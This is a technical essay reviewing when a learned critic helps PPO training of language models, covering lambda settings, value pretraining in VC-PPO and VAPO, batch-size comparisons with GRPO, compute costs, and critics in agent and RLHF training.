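With λ = 1, the estimated advantage of continuing is 1.0 higher than that of giving up, which is the real difference in reward, but with λ = 0.95 giving up scores 0.3 higher. Stopping immediately replaces the critic's low prediction with the actual reward, so the estimate counts the whole change. If the policy continues, the rise is spread over 150 tokens, and the estimate mostly counts the first few dozen. Shortcuts also benefit, since a token that led to a wrong answer within ten tokens would get about +0.33, more than a token that led to a full solution.

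The critic's low starting values can therefore explain the shortening, if the policy sometimes samples early endings or shortcuts that training can reinforce. *VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance paper, describes a similar PPO run in which the model ended up answering without any reasoning. The best evidence is that the collapse in length disappeared when Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on the starting policy's returns before reinforcement learning began.

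However, this extra training corrected two errors at once. The starting critic misjudged fragments, and it had also learned the scale of a reward model (*VAPO* gives −4 to 4 as an example), while the actual rewards were 1 and −1. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, and Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as the critic adjusting to the new range. In RLHF, the critic usually starts from the same reward model that scores the finished response, so its scale is already correct. The collapse may therefore be worse with checkable rewards than in RLHF.

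Fatemi and colleagues propose a different explanation for changes in length, one that doesn't depend on critic errors. With λ below 1, the final reward mainly affects the last $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, so the average over a response of $T$ tokens is about $R/(T(1-\lambda))$ per token, where $R$ is roughly the final reward. Longer responses therefore get a weaker penalty per token when they are wrong and a weaker bonus when they are correct. By this argument, training on failures lengthens responses and training on successes shortens them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and the loss fell as its responses grew longer.

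The policy in the ByteDance experiment probably failed most of its problems at first, so by this account, its responses should have grown longer rather than collapsing. The account may have failed there because the reward had a much smaller effect than the rise in the critic's predictions. With a reward of ±1, a response of 1,000 tokens and λ = 0.95, the reward contributes about 0.02 to the average advantage. A rise of 0.01 per token in the critic's predictions contributes about 0.20, ten times as much.

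### A reward that fades with distance

Poor starting values would do less damage if the critic corrected them quickly, but λ can slow this down. Many PPO implementations don't train the critic directly on the observed return. They add the advantage estimate to the critic's own prediction and use the sum as the target. With a single reward $R$ at the end, the target is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{l-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{n-1}R$$

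With λ = 0.95, the reward's weight in the critic's training target shrinks to about 0.006 over 100 tokens, as it does in the advantage. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions. Yuan and colleagues argue that early prefixes in long responses therefore get almost no signal from the reward.

The signal still reaches earlier prefixes, but with a delay. Once the critic has learned the values of the last prefixes, these enter the targets for the prefixes before them. Each round moves the correction back by roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, or 20 at λ = 0.95. A 48-token summary needs two or three rounds, while a 10,000-token solution needs about 500, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. With λ = 1, the target is the observed return at every prefix, so there is no delay.

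*DeepSeek-R1* shows how much the choice of λ can matter. DeepSeek trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token, on MATH problems, which have checkable answers. With λ = 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1.0 it came close. DeepSeek concluded that PPO can compete if developers tune it, but that GRPO is more practical for large models because PPO needs this tuning and an extra network.

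Other groups that used λ = 1 with checkable rewards also had good results with PPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found plain PPO stable at this setting and that the Logic-RL project found it clearly better than GRPO. PPO's poor reputation on reasoning tasks may therefore come partly from a default λ that suits shorter text. But DeepSeek's account mentions only one λ, so its comparison doesn't show whether the lower setting harmed training through the critic's targets, the policy's advantages or both.

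### Value pretraining and separate settings of λ

Yuan and colleagues call their repaired version of PPO value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. It changes two things:

- **Value pretraining.** Before reinforcement learning, the policy stays frozen and writes responses, and the critic trains on their observed returns until its loss and explained variance level off.
- **Separate settings of λ.** The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the reward reaches every prefix in full. The policy's advantages use a lower λ, 0.95 by default, to limit noise.

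The paper reports that these changes raised accuracy on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0 percent. This compares a PPO run with a limit of 8,000 tokens to a VC-PPO run with 16,000. At the longer limit, the paper's table of results gives 48.8 percent for VC-PPO and 38.9 for GRPO. At the shorter limit, the improvement over PPO was from 5.6 to 41.9, which is still very large:

| Method, 8,000-token limit | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
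|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The researchers ran ablations, removing one change at a time, but these don't fully support the paper's conclusions. The result without separate settings of λ is also 29.4 and matches the last row of the table on every benchmark except a programming one, so it seems to come from a run with λ = 1 for both networks. Such a run tests whether the policy benefits from a lower λ, but not what happens when the reward fades from the critic's targets. No run removed value pretraining alone.

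Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. They suggest that the longest pretraining led to overfitting. They report no repeated runs, so the five-point drop between 100 and 150 steps could also be chance.

Most surprisingly, the policy did 12 points worse with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95. DeepSeek and Kazemnejad and colleagues both found the opposite. A better critic would explain the difference, because smaller errors mean less bias at any given λ. After pretraining on observed returns, the critic may have been accurate enough that the reduction in noise from the lower λ outweighed its remaining errors.

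Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering the policy's λ even slightly below 1 can help. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles with checkable answers, they lowered it from 1 to 0.999888, at which the reward keeps about 40 percent of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Two runs per setting showed clear gains for both the ordinary critic and the critic with extra information. They note that earlier studies mostly compared 1 with much smaller values and so could have missed this range.

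Yuan and colleagues also give a proof that "plugging in an arbitrary value function" adds no bias to the policy gradient. The proof writes the advantage as a weighted average of returns over different numbers of steps, minus the critic's prediction at the current prefix. It then drops the subtracted prediction, which is valid because that prediction is a baseline. But every return in the average except the last also ends with the critic's prediction at a later prefix. When the only reward comes at the end, those returns consist entirely of that prediction.

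Errors in the critic do not bias the policy gradient at λ = 1, but they can when λ is lower. Suppose a critic predicts 1 for any prefix that contains the word "therefore" and 0 for every other prefix. With λ = 0.95, writing "therefore" a few hundred tokens before the end would earn an advantage of nearly +1, whether or not the answer was right. In the failed PPO run, a poor value function at λ = 0.95 steered the policy toward short responses.

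The policy and the critic's targets can use different settings of λ without creating a new source of bias, because the bias depends only on the policy's λ and on how wrong the predictions are. This is enough to justify the separate settings, but it also makes value pretraining more important.

### A setting of λ that depends on length

*VAPO*, which ByteDance published in April 2025, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length $l$ of each response:

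$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The paper sets $\alpha = 0.05$. The quantity $1/(1-\lambda)$, which says roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks before the critic's predictions take over, is then $\alpha l$, or 5 percent of the response:

| Response length | λ | Tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

For responses shorter than 400 tokens, VAPO's setting relies on the critic more than the usual $\lambda = 0.95$ does, and for longer ones it relies on the critic less. But even in a long response, the final reward's weight at the first token is only about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths, whatever the length. VAPO's advantages for the opening of a solution depend almost entirely on the critic, so the method can work only if the critic is reasonably good. By contrast, the setting used by Venkatraman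 and colleagues extends about 8,900 tokens ahead, which is further than their longest response.

The results suggest that it was good enough. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and removed one change at a time. The figures are average percentages of AIME 2024 problems solved:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate settings of λ | 33 |
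| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

These runs fill two gaps in the earlier ablations. Removing value pretraining alone brought back the collapse. Removing the separate settings lowered the score by 27 points. *VAPO* attributes this loss to the fading reward, so that run presumably used a λ below 1 for the critic's targets. Three repeated runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

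VAPO also includes four other changes, such as extra training on correct responses and a looser upper limit on PPO's probability ratio. Removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The losses from all seven ablations add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between PPO and VAPO, so the changes depend on one another. The length-dependent λ would therefore not necessarily add 15 points in another system.

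In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao and Cheng (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that VAPO can't give precise guidance over long reasoning. They point out that λ only changes how the estimate weighs the critic's predictions, so if the critic assigns nearly the same value to a good and a bad early step, no λ below 1 recovers the difference from those predictions. They add that networks tend to smooth over the sharp drop in value after a single error, and that small differences between early values may disappear in noise.

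Ordinary critics' poor results in the ranking tests are consistent with this part of the critique. When the reward comes at the end, the change in the chance of overall success is exactly the advantage the policy gradient needs, so Shao and Cheng go too far when they suggest that predicting this chance is too blunt a guide for individual steps. The difficulty is estimating the change accurately. Their paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much accuracy VAPO loses to these problems. VAPO's results show that a critic can be useful despite them.

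### A critic that shares the policy's network

The critic's errors can also damage the policy through shared weights, not only through the advantage. In PPO, the policy and the critic are often two output layers on one shared network (*KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, 2025), so training the critic changes the weights that the policy uses to write text. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so a critic that is off by 3 produces a gradient on the shared weights ten times as large as one that is off by 0.3.

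Setting λ = 1 or using a larger batch doesn't prevent this. PPO's clipping doesn't either, because it limits only the policy term of the loss. The danger is greatest at the start of training, when the critic's output layer is usually untrained, its errors are large, and the policy could lose the most of what it learned in earlier training.

For this reason, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* replaced the shared network that Ziegler and colleagues had used with separate networks of the same size for the policy and the critic. The paper explains that this stops updates to the value function from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training", and supports the choice with an ablation comparing the two designs. The separation also allowed the critic to start from the reward model while the policy started from the fine-tuned language model.

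### Which harms appear with human-preference rewards

The shared-network ablation used rewards learned from human comparisons, so the harm from sharing a network is not specific to mathematics. Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison of settings in RLHF also supports the finding that a low λ is harmful, and a biased critic may explain why their PPO responses were unusually short. The evidence that starting the value model from a reward model causes a collapse comes from long mathematical reasoning, and experience in RLHF mostly suggests the opposite.

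*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed replication of OpenAI's summarization work, found the same low early values. A critic initialized from the reward model gave negative values to most tokens before the end of the summary. The paper still recommends this initialization because it can greatly improve the policy's first gradients and reduce the policy's drift during training. The original summarization system also used it, with λ = 0.95, and its policies learned to write longer summaries.

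Length is probably the main reason for the difference. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so the final reward still has a weight of $0.95^{47}$, or about 9 percent, at the first token of a 48-token summary. The critic also needs only a few rounds to correct its early values, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far in the meantime.

Comparisons of starting points for the critic give mixed results. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), a critic that started from the reward model had larger losses during the first few iterations than one that started from the fine-tuned language model. But after about 20 iterations, its losses were lower and the policy earned higher rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that the starting point hardly affected convergence and mattered only for numerical stability early on.

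Both reports train the critic before the policy starts to learn, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely available training framework, also freezes the policy at first. Value pretraining was therefore used in RLHF before VC-PPO, mainly to steady the first updates. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) started the critic from the reward model, computed advantages with λ = 1, and reported stable training. The formula predicts this, because at λ = 1 low early values are only errors in the baseline.

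In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tested resets of the critic, which erase what it has learned, on a summarization task. They used a large reward model in place of human judges. Resetting the critic and the optimizer during a PPO run did no harm: the win rate was 60.0 percent with the reset and 59.6 percent without it. But their own method, which retrains the reward model and resets the critic in every phase, did worse when the phases were shorter. They suspect that the critic was inaccurate for too much of each short phase. Shorter phases also changed how often the reward model was retrained, and each setting had a single run, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

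Training can also be noisy even when the critic's values are perfect, because a preference score depends on the random sampling of later tokens and on the reward model's errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, attribute much of RLHF's instability to spreading one such score over hundreds of tokens. Their method divides the score among the sentences and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence.

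Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Ordinary PPO didn't collapse in the main runs. It stayed closest to the starting model and ended with the lowest reward of the methods compared, which looks more like slow learning than instability. GPT-4o-mini preferred responses from their new method, which divides the score among sentences before dividing it among tokens, in 53 percent of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 36.5 percent. Dividing the score directly among tokens was less stable at high learning rates, and they argue that dividing it this finely amplifies the reward model's noise. Their experiments changed the reward signal and didn't measure the critic's errors, so we can't tell from them how much of the noise a better critic would remove.

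## When a critic repays its cost

Even a perfect critic can remove only part of the noise in training. For a single prompt $x$, the variance of the return splits into two terms at any position $t$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid x)=\mathrm{Var}\left(V(s_t)\mid x\right)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s_t)\mid x\right]$$

The first term is the spread in value among the prefixes the policy might have written by that point, so it measures how much the text so far affects the reward. The second term is the variation in reward that comes from later tokens. Subtracting the prompt's average reward leaves both terms in the advantage, while subtracting the prefix's value removes the first.

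Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, so a pass/fail reward has a variance of 0.25. How much of this a perfect critic removes for the tokens just after the halfway point depends on how far the chance of success has moved by then:

| Chance of success halfway, each equally likely | Variance removed | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every response | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
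| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the third row, the critic helps with those tokens about as much as using 2.8 times as many responses would, but in the second row it barely helps.

A real critic adds its own mean squared error to the remaining variance. It therefore beats the prompt's average reward in the third row if its typical error is below 0.4, but in the second row only if that error is below 0.1. The ordinary critic that Shan and colleagues tested in mathematics had a typical error of about 0.25. A critic with that error would help in the third row but hurt in the second.

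Group averages have errors too. If the baseline is the average of the other responses in a group of $k$, its noise adds $0.25/(k-1)$ to the variance, which is 0.036 for a group of eight and 0.25 for a group of two. A critic can therefore be a better baseline than a small group's average even if it has learned only how hard each problem is.

These figures assume λ = 1. With a lower λ, a critic can also remove some of the noise from later tokens, but its errors then bias the update.

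### Batch size and reliance on the critic

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues at Scale AI published the broadest comparison so far of PPO and GRPO. They gave both methods the same objective for the policy and varied the batch size, meaning the number of responses or attempts per update. More than 1,200 training runs covered three kinds of task:

- **Simulated control.** Small networks learned to swing up a pendulum or make a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah). Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with the whole reward at the end.
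- **Single-turn mathematics.** A 3-billion-parameter model wrote solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, with a checkable reward.
- **Terminal agents.** A 4-billion-parameter model ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Hidden tests then scored the result.

They controlled PPO's reliance on the critic through the length-dependent λ from *VAPO*. At the three settings, α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, the final reward keeps about 0.005, 14 and 51 percent of its weight at the first token of a long response. Only 96 of the runs trained language models, and just nine of those trained agents. The average test scores, in percent, were:

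| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Agents, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
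| Agents, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Agents, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO generally scored higher than GRPO with small batches. In mathematics, with batches of 1,024 responses, GRPO scored higher than the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and matched the other two. With terminal agents, GRPO scored up to 5.9 points lower than PPO with batches of 512 attempts and matched it at 2,048.

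The agent results come from one training run per setting. The reported uncertainty reflects variation between evaluations of the same model, not between training runs. All four PPO runs at the two smaller batch sizes beat the matching GRPO run, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the exact batch size at which the two methods perform equally well is uncertain. Both language models were also small, and Wei and colleagues did not vary the size of the policy or the critic.

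*VAPO* beat a critic-free method at a batch size of 512 with α = 0.05, which relies on the critic even more than the heaviest setting here. This may seem to contradict the results for heavy bootstrapping, but *VAPO* used a much larger model, longer responses and several other changes, so the two results are hard to compare.

### Why larger batches favor GRPO

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover with two properties of each method's updates. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so it is 1 if they point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the update from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

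$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't raise the expected cosine above the alignment $c$. Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO's bootstrapping critic lowers the alignment to 0.8 and the noise scale to 1,000. With 256 responses, the expected cosine is 0.25 for GRPO and 0.36 for PPO. With 16,384 responses, it is 0.90 for GRPO and 0.78 for PPO. The two methods are equal at about 4,300 responses.

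In the control tasks, the researchers could check this against the true gradient, which they estimated from about two million episodes. The formula's median error in HalfCheetah was only 0.003. PPO's updates always had lower alignment than GRPO's, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training went on. The measurements don't cover language models, whose training also uses slightly outdated responses and a different optimizer.

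GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. In the pendulum task, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the two less heavily bootstrapped versions of PPO still led at 65,536, the largest batch tested.

The likely reason is that each extra action adds noise while the task still ends in a single reward. Eric Jang warns in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026) that this noise could grow with the square of the response's length in the worst case. But Wei and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the variance grows at most in proportion to length if the average squared gradient of each action stays bounded. Given the text so far, the gradient for the next token averages zero, so the gradients for different tokens are uncorrelated and their squared sizes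 add up. GRPO's measured noise scale rose 41-fold in the pendulum task and 28-fold in HalfCheetah as episodes became 40 times longer.

### Does the gain come from prefix values?

PPO's lead at small batches doesn't by itself show that the values of unfinished text were useful. At a batch size of 4, GRPO trained on two problems with two responses each, while PPO trained on four problems. If the reward is pass/fail and each response has an even chance of passing, both responses to a problem get the same reward half the time, and GRPO learns nothing from them. A critic that predicted only the difficulty of each problem would avoid this.

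The critics in the main runs also received information that the policy didn't have: a reference solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state for agents. Wei and colleagues repeated the mathematics runs at α = 1.5 with an ordinary critic, which had no reference solution. Near the start of a response, the two critics predicted the reward about equally well. At the last token, the critic with the reference solution explained 97 percent of the variance in rewards, and the ordinary one explained 53 percent. A perfect critic would explain 100 percent there, because the answer is already complete.

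Yet this large improvement in late predictions hardly affected the policy. Across batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, accuracy on validation problems differed by at most 0.9 points, and the average over the five test benchmarks by at most 0.3. This suggests that most of PPO's advantage in mathematics came from the critic's estimates of how hard each problem was, or of how the value changed early in the response. A critic given only the prompt would separate these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

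The result also conflicts with the clear gains that Venkatraman and colleagues got from privileged critics, especially in Sudoku. Their Sudoku responses were up to eight times as long, and half-filled grids are unusually hard to value, so the extra information could improve the critic's estimates more.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that values within a response matter for agents. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. After 400 steps, the version whose critic estimated a separate value for each token scored 89.8 percent on AIME 2025, while two versions with one value per turn scored 85.8 and 87.3 percent. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the scores were 66.8, 60.5 and 62.8 percent, in the same order. The versions with one value per turn also used a different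 schedule for λ, which may explain part of the gap.

### The price in computing time

A critic saves GPU time when it uses less than the responses it replaces would have. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 hours of GPU time and the GRPO run 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more hours, which they left out because all their PPO runs shared it. For a developer doing only one run, PPO would take about 141 hours in total, still less than half of GRPO's time.

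At 2,048 attempts, PPO and GRPO scored equally well, but GRPO needed 18 to 29 percent less computing time. PPO's critic therefore added computation without visibly improving the scores. For agents, whether a critic is worth using depends mainly on the compute and money each attempt requires, since generating text took about 80 percent of GRPO's estimated GPU time, and sandboxes and paid tools cost extra.

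These figures also leave out the work needed to train a critic well. Hou and colleagues found that a poorly initialized critic was a major bottleneck, and they needed extensive pretraining to fix it. They also updated the critic twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Without the second update, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 74.8 to 69.8 percent, and without freezing, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3 to 90.6 percent. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on their method, describes the errors of a critic without such pretraining as its central problem.

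A larger batch may help the critic less than it helps the policy, so the best batch size may differ between the two networks. In PPO runs on mathematics, science and logic problems, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the policy's gradients became smaller as the batch grew, while the critic's stayed about the same size and were noisier.

### Waiting for the slowest response

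Groups can cause delays that a comparison of accuracy at equal batch sizes can miss. In synchronous training, the policy writes a whole batch before learning from it, so everything waits for the slowest response with or without groups. Many systems for agents are asynchronous. They keep generating text while the policy trains, and each finished attempt can go straight into training. With GRPO, though, an attempt has to wait for the rest of its group to finish, because the baseline is the group's average.

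Suppose one attempt in ten takes much longer than the others. A group of 8 has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one slow attempt, and a group of 16 has an 81 percent chance. The finished attempts become outdated while they wait for the slow ones, because the policy that generated them keeps changing. With a critic, one attempt per prompt is enough, so only the slow attempts become outdated.

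Hou and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 30-billion-parameter model and 128 attempts per update. Their critic-based method used 128 prompts with one attempt each, and GRPO used 16 prompts with eight each. Both ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the policy generated them. The critic-based method scored 3.8 to 4.3 points higher on four mathematics benchmarks and 2.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The methods did about equally well for roughly the first 400 steps.

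The baseline, the waiting and the number of different prompts in each batch all changed at once in this comparison. When the researchers kept one attempt per prompt but replaced the critic with an average of each prompt's recent rewards, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8 percent, no better than before reinforcement learning. So the critic was essential with only one attempt per prompt. It is less clear how much of the lead over GRPO came from the critic's values. The batch size was also in the range where Wei and colleagues found PPO ahead. Their GRPO agents trained asynchronously in groups of 16 and still caught up with PPO at 2,048 attempts, so waiting doesn't always put groups at a disadvantage.

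### The critic in GLM-5.2

The best-known return to critics is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, describes it as a model for long tasks with a context of a million tokens. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that earlier GLM models learned with GRPO, and that Z.ai switched to PPO because it had to split long attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average.

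Two papers by researchers at Tsinghua University explain the reasons in more detail. Several of the researchers did the work as interns at Z.ai, and both papers state that Z.ai used their methods to train GLM-5.2. Hou and colleagues give the waiting problem as one reason for using a critic. They add that some environments allow only one attempt per prompt, for example when an agent acts in a live system that nobody can reset.

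*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks that don't fit in the model's context. When the context is nearly full, the agent writes a summary of its work and continues from that, up to three times per attempt. This makes running times vary more, so groups take longer to finish. It also makes attempts harder to compare, since one may be a single long piece and another may be four pieces with three summaries between them. Each piece starts from a different summary, and a group average can't show whether a particular summary left the agent in a good position. A critic can judge this, at least in principle, because it predicts the result from the text the agent has.

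Unequal pieces don't make a group average impossible. One can still compare the final rewards of whole attempts and give every piece of an attempt the same advantage. Li and colleagues tested such a method with a 106-billion-parameter model:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Group method | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| PPO with a critic | 66.4 | 26.2 |
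| The same, averaging the loss over pieces | 60.0 | 21.3 |

The last row makes the critic's contribution uncertain. Averaging the loss over pieces gives more weight to attempts with many summaries, and this change alone removed almost all of PPO's gain. Unless the group method weighted its tokens the same way as the full version of PPO, the weighting could account for the gap between them.

Neither paper compares GLM-5.2 with a version trained without a critic. The model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from its predecessor's 62.0, but its architecture and context length also changed, so the increase doesn't measure the critic's benefit. Z.ai's choice does show that a critic can be made to work at this scale and that the company thought it worthwhile for long tasks.

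### The case for doing without one on short tasks

Many developers who accept critics for long agent tasks still see no need for them on short ones. BestHub's *Is GRPO Obsolete?* states that GRPO remains effective and needs little compute for short tasks with checkable answers. Short responses take little compute to generate, so a developer can reduce noise by generating more of them, and the group average requires no second network or pretraining.

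Jang also argues that dividing a response into tokens would reduce noise if there were good rewards for individual tokens, but nobody has a reliable way to assign them. This is a good reason not to expect any benefit from the division alone. However, a critic can make the division useful without new rewards, so Jang's argument depends on critics being poor or unnecessary.

The control experiments support the view for very short tasks. With 5 actions, GRPO led at every batch size in the pendulum task and from a batch size of 16 upward in HalfCheetah. The mathematics results are less clear, because PPO led on single-turn problems when batches were small. Whether a task counts as "short" therefore depends on both the number of turns and whether the developer can generate enough responses that noise is no longer the main limit.

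Length also doesn't determine how much noise a perfect critic could remove. A three-sentence answer's reward may be nearly settled after the first sentence, for instance if that sentence refuses a reasonable request. A critic could then remove most of the noise for the other two sentences. But when text is this short, the developer might get the same benefit with less compute by sampling a few extra responses.

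### Chat responses scored by a reward model

Ordinary RLHF has most of the features that favor group baselines over a critic. A batch of 1,024 chat responses with 200 tokens each contains about 205,000 tokens, no more than about three maximum-length attempts at a terminal task. Large batches are therefore practical, and little time is spent waiting for slow responses. Reward model scores are seldom tied, so nearly every group provides a training signal.

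Subtracting the group average also cancels a reward model's arbitrary offsets between prompts, because each offset shifts the scores of all responses in a group equally. A critic has to learn each offset from the text, and any mistake adds noise. This may partly explain why Ahmadian and colleagues' critic brought no benefit on chat and summaries.

To be worth using here, a critic would have to predict differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the responses' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the values of half-written responses have a standard deviation of 0.3, a perfect critic removes 9 percent of the variance for the tokens that follow, which is about the same benefit as sampling 10 percent more responses. A critic with a typical error above 0.3 would do worse than the prompt's exact average score. If the opening sentence largely determines the score, the values of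 half-written responses might have a standard deviation of 0.9, and a perfect critic would remove 81 percent of the variance.

It is unclear which of these is closer to typical chat. None of the comparisons by Wei, Hou or Li and their colleagues used a reward model trained on people's preferences, and Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to RLHF without agents or to shorter responses.

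A simulated writing task tested a critic when the policy got only one response per prompt. A language model judged each text's quality and style, and the favored style changed twice during training, as a user's taste might. After each change, the policy's rewards recovered faster with a critic than with an average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old taste for a while. Texts in the wrong style got a reward of 0, and a reader can usually recognize a style within a sentence or two, so the task was probably a favorable case for estimating the value of unfinished text. The experiment also didn't compare the critic with averaging rewards over a group of responses to the same prompt, the obvious alternative wherever a prompt can be used more than once.

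Chat products that learn from live users often can't get ratings for a whole group of replies to the same prompt. A user who rates one reply in the middle of a conversation won't usually rate seven more, and someone else's ratings may reflect different tastes. A developer could score the extra replies with a reward model, but then the group's baseline would be only as good as that model. A critic trained on the users' own ratings is a plausible alternative, though it would start with few ratings and have to keep up with changing tastes.

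For ordinary RLHF, sampling continuations of half-written replies would measure a critic's errors. It would also show how much the expected score varies between half-written replies to the same prompt. Comparing the errors with this variation would show whether the critic's baseline removes more noise than it adds. Repeating the training runs at several batch sizes would show whether the difference justifies a second network.
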